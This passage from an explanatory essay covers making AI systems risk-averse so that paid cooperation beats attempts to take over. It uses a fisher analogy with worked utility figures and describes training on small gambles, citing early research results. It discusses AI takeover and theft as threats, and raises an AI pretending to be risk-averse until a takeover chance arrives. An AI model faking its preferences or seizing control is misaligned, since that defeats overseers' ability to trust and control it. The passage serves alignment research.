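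The same preferences could restrain the fisher who might drive the others away. At γ = 0.9, following the full-lake rule is worth 100 tons and owning the whole lake is worth 500. If an attempt to drive them away has a 50% chance of success and failure leaves the fisher with nothing, the average result is 250 tons, so a fisher who values every ton equally would try it. With α = 0.01 per ton, following the rule is worth 0.63 and the attempt 0.50, so the fisher would leave the others alone. This fisher would still be patient enough to spare the fish, but would make the attempt if its chance of success were above about 64%.

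Designers don't need to set α precisely. With α = 0.000001, the payment in the main example rises to $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be affordable for a very capable AI. But if α is too high, the AI may prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to earning a larger but less certain payment.

It is harder to know whether training would produce these preferences in the high-stakes choices where they matter. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests offering AIs real choices between small gambles, such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, and rewarding the choices that fit the formula. Researchers could train on prizes below $1,000 and test on prizes of up to $100,000, but they can't safely offer a real chance to take over the world. An AI that already wanted much more than these prizes might also pretend to be risk-averse until it had such a chance.

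Early results on training AIs to be risk-averse are encouraging but limited. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports that risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to hypothetical choices with astronomical stakes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training models to adopt a risk-averse character also worked in situations unlike those in training. The models tested had between 9 and 31 billion parameters, and the paper leaves open whether their preferences are consistent enough for people to buy their cooperation.
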